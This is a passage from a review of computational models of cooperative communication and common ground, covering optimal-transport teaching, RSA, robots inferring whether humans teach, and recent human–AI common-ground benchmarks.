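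The transport model also requires a total for each word, and the paper does not report which totals produced the fit. The totals can't have been equal in an exact plan, because "none" fits only zero red apples. Its total must equal the prior probability of zero red apples, which is 0.18³, or about 0.006.

One small data set can't settle much. "None" and "all" determine the answer by themselves, so the data test the models only on how people divide their bets among one, two and three after hearing "some". Those bets provide about two independent numbers, and each model has about two quantities to adjust. The re-analysis also leaves out the most interesting part of the original study. The online tutorial *Modeling pragmatic inference* explains that Goodman and Stuhlmüller wanted to know what listeners infer when the speaker has seen only some of the apples.

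The second comparison uses numerals, as in "two of the apples are red". If "two" literally means "at least two", and likewise for the other numerals, the table is triangular. Full reasoning then leads to the reading "exactly two", with an index of 1, while the one-step model has an index of only 0.5. Wang and colleagues say that the full solution agrees better with experiments on people, but this part of their paper presents only a simulation, without human data.

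The size of the gap depends on the meaning of "zero" and the value of λ. The index is 0.5 if "zero" means "at least zero", which is true of any number of apples. If "zero" means exactly zero, the one-step index rises to 0.70. The comparison also sets λ to 1. With the original table and the λ of 3.4 from the first comparison, the one-step index would be 0.74. A listener for whom "two" means "exactly two" doesn't need to reason about the speaker.

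### How many steps people take

An online game that Zaslavsky and colleagues re-analysed tests depth of reasoning more directly. Listeners heard a word such as "glasses" and had to pick one of three characters. The first had only a moustache, the second had glasses and a moustache, and the third had glasses and a hat. A speaker who meant the third could have said "hat", so "glasses" probably means the second.

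This table is triangular too, so with equal priors a fully cooperative listener would be certain of that answer. RSA's predictions got closer to people's choices over the first few rounds and then further away. Its best version used one round with α = 0.9, and its predictions correlated with the choices at 0.98. The rate–distortion version did almost as well, at 0.97, but with five rounds and α = 1.2. The data therefore don't determine exactly how many rounds people use, but they are evidence against full convergence.

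Other researchers also doubt that people reason very deeply. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, cite earlier work in which models of this kind gained their predictive power within a few layers of reasoning about other minds. Rubio-Fernandez, Berke and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *Tracking minds in communication*, point out that recursive reasoning is demanding, yet people adjust to each other almost word by word. They suggest that much of this adjustment relies on expectations learned from experience, such as that "the" will prompt a listener to think of something familiar.

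Defenders of the transport theory can reply that it describes the problem people solve, not the steps they take. Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that quick word-level habits might often produce the same result as slower reasoning about whole sentences. But this defence holds only if people's answers end up near the converged solution, and in the game with the characters the average answers did not. Perhaps some listeners reasoned all the way to that solution and others took the words literally, which could produce similar averages. Testing this would require looking at individual listeners.

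### When belief is not the only goal

People also communicate to get things done. In an experiment reported in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (Yun, Stacy and Gao, 2021), participants saw five coloured shapes on a grid and knew which one was the target. They could walk to it or send a partner one word, naming a colour or a shape. Each step cost money, and a barrier sometimes made one of the other shapes harder for the partner to reach.

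In the simpler trials, the best word in that situation fitted both the target and the hard-to-reach shape. It was still clear enough if both players assumed that the participant would fetch anything the partner couldn't easily reach. Participants chose this word 91% of the time when the barrier was on the partner's side and 77% when it was on their own. A simulated RSA speaker chose it 17.5% of the time when the barrier was on the speaker's side, but never when it was on the partner's side, because a partner who misunderstood would then have had a long walk. In harder trials, moving the barrier didn't significantly affect which word people chose.

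The study had only 21 students after exclusions. The simulated speaker was also programmed to treat its partner as taking words literally, so another version of RSA might do better. Still, the result suggests that people use the division of labour to interpret a word. A transport model could include this by giving the hard-to-reach shape a low prior probability, but the modeller would then have made the inference that participants had to make themselves.

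Speakers may also want to direct attention. Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues describe people who say "my blue cup" when no other cup is in sight, because naming the colour makes the cup easier to find. If M records only which objects a phrase fits, "cup" and "blue cup" are equally good, and the theory doesn't explain why a speaker would add "blue".

Ho and colleagues make a related point about actions. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes wants her to learn, but he also wants the shoes tied. In the transport theory, a cost that depends only on the action drops out during scaling, but one that depends on both the action and the goal can change the cross-ratios and therefore the plan. A modeller could use such costs to represent practical aims, but would have to decide how to weigh tying the shoes against teaching the lesson.

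## When teacher and learner know different things

Almost everything so far has assumed that the teacher and the learner work from the same M and the same priors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no two people do, so in 2020 they also studied agents who each compute a plan from a slightly different version of the common ground.

### Small errors in the common ground

They prove two results for any fixed λ. First, as the differences in M and the priors shrink to zero, so does the difference between the plans (continuity). Agents who estimate the common ground from experience will therefore settle on stable plans as their experience grows. Second, if M has no zeros, the plan has derivatives of every order (smoothness). An agent who discovers an error can use the first derivatives to adjust the old plan, without scaling the new table from scratch. In simulations with 100,000 random tables,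 this linear correction worked very well after errors in M and modestly after errors in the prior over data. But the agent must already know how the two tables differ, and finding that out is usually the hard part of clearing up a misunderstanding.

To test larger errors, Wang and colleagues drew random 100×100 tables, a million per plotted point, and raised 3% of the entries in one agent's copy by up to the value of the table's largest entry. As the errors grew, full scaling held up better than a one-step model, and its plans changed less. In a second set of simulations, with tables from 25×25 to 400×400, the larger the table, the more likely full scaling was to beat the one-step model.

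This is fair evidence that full scaling works despite scattered mistakes. But a novice and an expert differ more systematically, for example when the novice can't see a distinction that applies throughout the subject. Wang and colleagues also report that errors in M do much more damage than errors in the priors, but they tested much smaller errors in the priors, at 15% of the largest entry.

The continuity theorem applies only where a plan exists. In the picture table, if the learner gives "dog" a prior of 0.51 instead of 0.5, the "animal" column becomes too small for the cat row, and the learner has no plan. The smoothness theorem applies only if the zeros stay in place, because replacing a zero with even a tiny number, such as the 0.01 in the earlier example, causes a disproportionate loss.

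Continuity guarantees that a small enough error does little harm, but not that any particular error is small enough. An example from the 2020 supplement makes this clear. The teacher and the learner have the tables

$$M_T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 6 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

They differ in one cell, by less than 2% of the largest entry. The teacher's table has a single positive diagonal, so with equal priors the teacher always pairs the first datum with the first hypothesis, and so on. The extra 0.1 gives the learner a second complete pairing, whose entries have a product of 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, against 1 for the teacher's pairing. The index drops from 1 to 0.41 at λ = 1, not far above the 1/3 that blind guessing would achieve. At λ = 2 it is 0.32. (The supplement has 0.25, which appears to be a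 slip.)

### Why greedy choices are fragile

A large λ can turn a trivial disagreement into a complete failure. Suppose the teacher and the learner hold these tables, again with equal priors:

$$M_T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.1 \\ 1.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The teacher thinks the first datum fits the first hypothesis slightly better, and the learner thinks it fits the second slightly better. In the teacher's plan, the odds of the preferred pairing are 1.1 to the power λ, and the learner's plan has the same odds for the opposite pairing. This gives the following values of the index:

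| λ | Both agents use the teacher's table | The agents use opposite tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

At λ = 1 the two agents barely communicate, so their disagreement hardly matters, but at λ = 40 each is nearly certain of a code that is the opposite of the other's. As λ grows, each plan concentrates on its table's leading diagonal, which is the one-to-one pairing with the largest product. A tiny change in M can change which diagonal leads. The plan varies continuously with M at every finite λ, but in the limit it jumps from one code to the other when the leading diagonal changes.

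Wang and colleagues state that at λ = 1 the index can't fall below one divided by the number of diagonals, which would be 1/2 for these tables. The exact value is 0.499, slightly below that bound, and it would be 0.375 if the entries were 3 and 1 instead of 1.1 and 1. So a moderate λ doesn't guarantee protection against large differences.

Their simulations with 50×50 tables show the same pattern. When they raised 30% of one agent's entries, the mismatch did more harm as λ increased from 0.1 to 40. The harm grew faster when the original entries were nearly equal, because a small error then changes the leading diagonal more easily.

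These results give the entropy bonus a purpose it lacked earlier, because some randomness protects a pair who may have misjudged each other. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between effective communication and robustness. But the protection isn't always worthwhile. In the two-by-two example, a pair whose tables are more likely than not to match would maximise their average success by being as greedy as possible. Randomness would suit them only if they cared especially about avoiding the worst outcome.

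### One agent in two roles

Shafto co-wrote the most basic criticism of the theory. In *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication* (2023), Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto argued that having the teacher and learner share M and both priors "trivializes" the problem, because it leaves only one agent.

Their argument starts from the fact that, in the 2020 theory, the teacher's and learner's transport problems have the same solution. If each agent's first guess about the other comes from M, both agents' costs are −log M plus terms that depend only on the row or only on the column. Those terms don't affect the solution when the row and column totals are fixed. A single person who knew M and the priors could therefore work out the whole code alone and play both parts.

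The mathematics is right, and it also applies to the robustness results. In those simulations the agents hold different tables, but each computes a plan as if the other's table matched its own. Neither agent allows for a difference or checks for one. The simulations therefore measure how badly two people do when each wrongly assumes they agree. This is useful to know, but it leaves out how people deal with disagreement.

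### Common ground as two sets of plans

Hao and colleagues replace the shared table with two sets of plans, one for the teacher to choose from and one for the learner. The agents also swap priors, so the teacher now has the prior over hypotheses and the learner has the prior over data. Every plan in the teacher's set must have the teacher's totals for hypotheses, and every plan in the learner's set must have the learner's totals for data. Smaller sets mean stronger assumptions about the other agent. If the sets overlap, the two agents can choose the same plan. Otherwise, they can only choose plans that are close to each other.

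The agents look for the pair of plans, *T* for the teacher and *L* for the learner, with the lowest cost:

$$D(T \,\|\, L) + (\varepsilon - 1)\, D(T \,\|\, r_L \otimes c_T) + w\, D(r_T \,\|\, r_L)$$

*D* is relative entropy, as before. The first term measures how much the plans disagree. The second measures how much information the teacher's choices carry, because $r_L \otimes c_T$ is the table in which data and hypotheses are independent. The third, with weight *w*, penalizes a teacher who uses the data more or less often than the learner expects.

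The value of ε determines what the agents want besides agreement. Suppose they know only each other's priors, and return to the two pictures with equal totals:

- If ε is above 1, information is a cost. The best plan for both agents is the independent table, so the teacher chooses pictures without regard to the meaning and the learner learns nothing.
- If ε equals 1, agreement is enough. Every plan that the agents share costs zero, including the useless one and the one that uses the cat picture for "dog".
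- If ε is below 1, information is a benefit. The two perfect codes, the usual one and the swapped one, tie for best.

Hao and colleagues recover the old theory as a special case, with ε equal to 1/λ, by restricting the learner to a single plan that the teacher knows and requiring the teacher to meet both sets of totals.

They also connect the problem to variational autoencoders, machine-learning systems in which one neural network, the encoder, compresses an item into a short code and another, the decoder, reconstructs the item from the code. The teacher corresponds to the encoder and the learner to the decoder. Apart from a constant, the new cost equals a loss function that Hao and Shafto had already used to train such a system. This connection lets the theory handle hypotheses that vary continuously, such as points in space, as well as discrete ones.

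In their simulations, small neural networks played the two agents. With ε = 1, training runs that started from different random settings ended at different shared plans, as the theory predicts. Runs in which the agents started with more definite preferences among the data ended with a higher cooperative index. When ε was below 1, lowering it further tended to make the two agents' plans differ more and to reduce the index. This is surprising, because with equal priors and as many data as hypotheses, the optimal pair of plans at any such ε is a perfect code with an index of 1. The networks apparently got stuck before reaching it, so this result may reflect the training method more than the theory.

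In another set of simulations, the teacher could use 100 data to convey points in space. At the best settings, the learner reconstructed the points well, although the teacher never used some of the data. Starting the networks from more widely varying settings made the reconstructions worse, which Hao and colleagues attribute to weaker common ground. They did not test the theory on people.

The theory also doesn't explain how two agents come to share a pair of sets, which Hao and colleagues call a separate, earlier problem. For example, the two perfect codes are tied, so if the teacher settles on one and the learner on the other, every message fails. Each then has a reason to switch, but the theory doesn't determine which code they should settle on, and if both switch at once they fail again. The simulations avoid this problem by training both networks together. People have to solve it by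 asking questions, noticing confusion and correcting each other, none of which the theory yet describes.

### Robots that expect to be taught

A robot that learns a goal by watching a person has to guess whether the person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the danger of guessing wrong with a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to get somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed will always take the grass. A robot that expects teaching and sees someone take the pavement will therefore conclude that grass is forbidden, even though the person may just have happened to go that way. After seeing the same thing, a robot that expected no teaching and started with even odds would still give the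 grass a one-in-three chance of being allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is worse than its opposite. Let $H_0$ be a literal human, who just pursues the goal, and $R_0$ a robot that expects this. Let $H_1$ be a human who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ a robot that expects such teaching. In any game where the two share a payoff, the possible pairs rank as follows from best to worst, though neighbours can tie. Each reason explains why a pair does at least as well as the next one:

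1. $H_1$ with $R_1$, because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$
2. $H_1$ with $R_0$, because teaching $R_0$ is at least as good as not teaching it
3. $H_0$ with $R_0$, because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$
4. $H_0$ with $R_1$

Expecting teaching that never comes is therefore the worst of the four cases, or at best equal to the others.

This complicates the earlier finding that full scaling is more robust than a single step. In those simulations the agents had different tables but always reasoned to the same depth, whereas here they reason to different depths. The proof doesn't carry over directly to the cooperative index, because it assumes the robot always gives the best response rather than choosing by probability. In the picture example, suppose the teacher picks at random among the pictures that fit. A learner who knows this and guesses in proportion to belief scores 2/3, while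 one who wrongly expects full cooperation scores 3/4, because treating the dog picture as a sure sign of "dog" means always choosing the likelier answer.

Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot then had to infer the rules from the participants' routes.

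As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people teach in different ways, and some hardly teach at all. The model of teaching better described only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. In a simulation where people followed that model 70% of the time, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

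This explains only part of the result, since at 90% the robot that expected teaching would still have been ahead. Giving it a more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's actions better but be worse for inferring their goals. The experiment shows that a good fit to human behaviour is not enough to justify expecting teaching, though it covers only one simple task and doesn't show that robots should never expect it.

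### People who expect machines to agree with them

People make a similar mistake about machines. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, asked 631 participants to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose for a picture. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the test pictures. The 76 participants who saw specific labels but no explanations predicted its choice correctly 85.3% of the time when it was right but only 32.5% when it was wrong. They seem to have expected it to choose the label they would have chosen themselves. The effect was stronger for more familiar categories.

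Another 66 participants saw example pictures, chosen with a one-step model of teaching to lead a simulated learner to the classifier's answer. They also saw maps of the parts of each image that had influenced the classifier. Their accuracy rose to 44.0% on the classifier's errors but fell to 78.9% on its correct answers. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%.

Much of this gain may come from a general readiness to expect mistakes, which helps in a test with so many of them. Signal-detection theory can separate this readiness from a real ability to tell errors from correct answers. The standard measure of that ability, which is 0 at chance, rises only from about 0.60 to 0.65 when calculated from the group averages. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people project their own beliefs onto a machine than that explanations correct this tendency. In a follow-up, *A Psychological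 Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) based a theory of how people read such maps on this projection. They propose that people compare the machine's explanation with the one they would have given, and the theory's predictions matched participants' judgements in a pre-registered study.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tested whether AI systems can keep track of what two people both understand. It used 13,077 expressions from recorded conversations in which one person guided another along a route, each with their own map. Vision-language models had to judge whether the two people understood an expression in the same way. Showing the models the maps improved their overall performance but made them report agreement too often. They tended to treat what was on the maps as already understood, without following how the conversation had established it. The bias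 was clearest in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and appeared to varying degrees in four others.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, now an old model. One partner could see the target pattern, and the other had to build it from four of 24 similar pieces. Pairs succeeded more often when the one giving instructions could see the work in progress, but they did not improve over four puzzles. Human pairs in earlier studies asked more questions and made more corrections when they lost the shared view, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 did less of both. The model often failed to clarify an instruction when asked, or kept the same assumption after the person corrected it.
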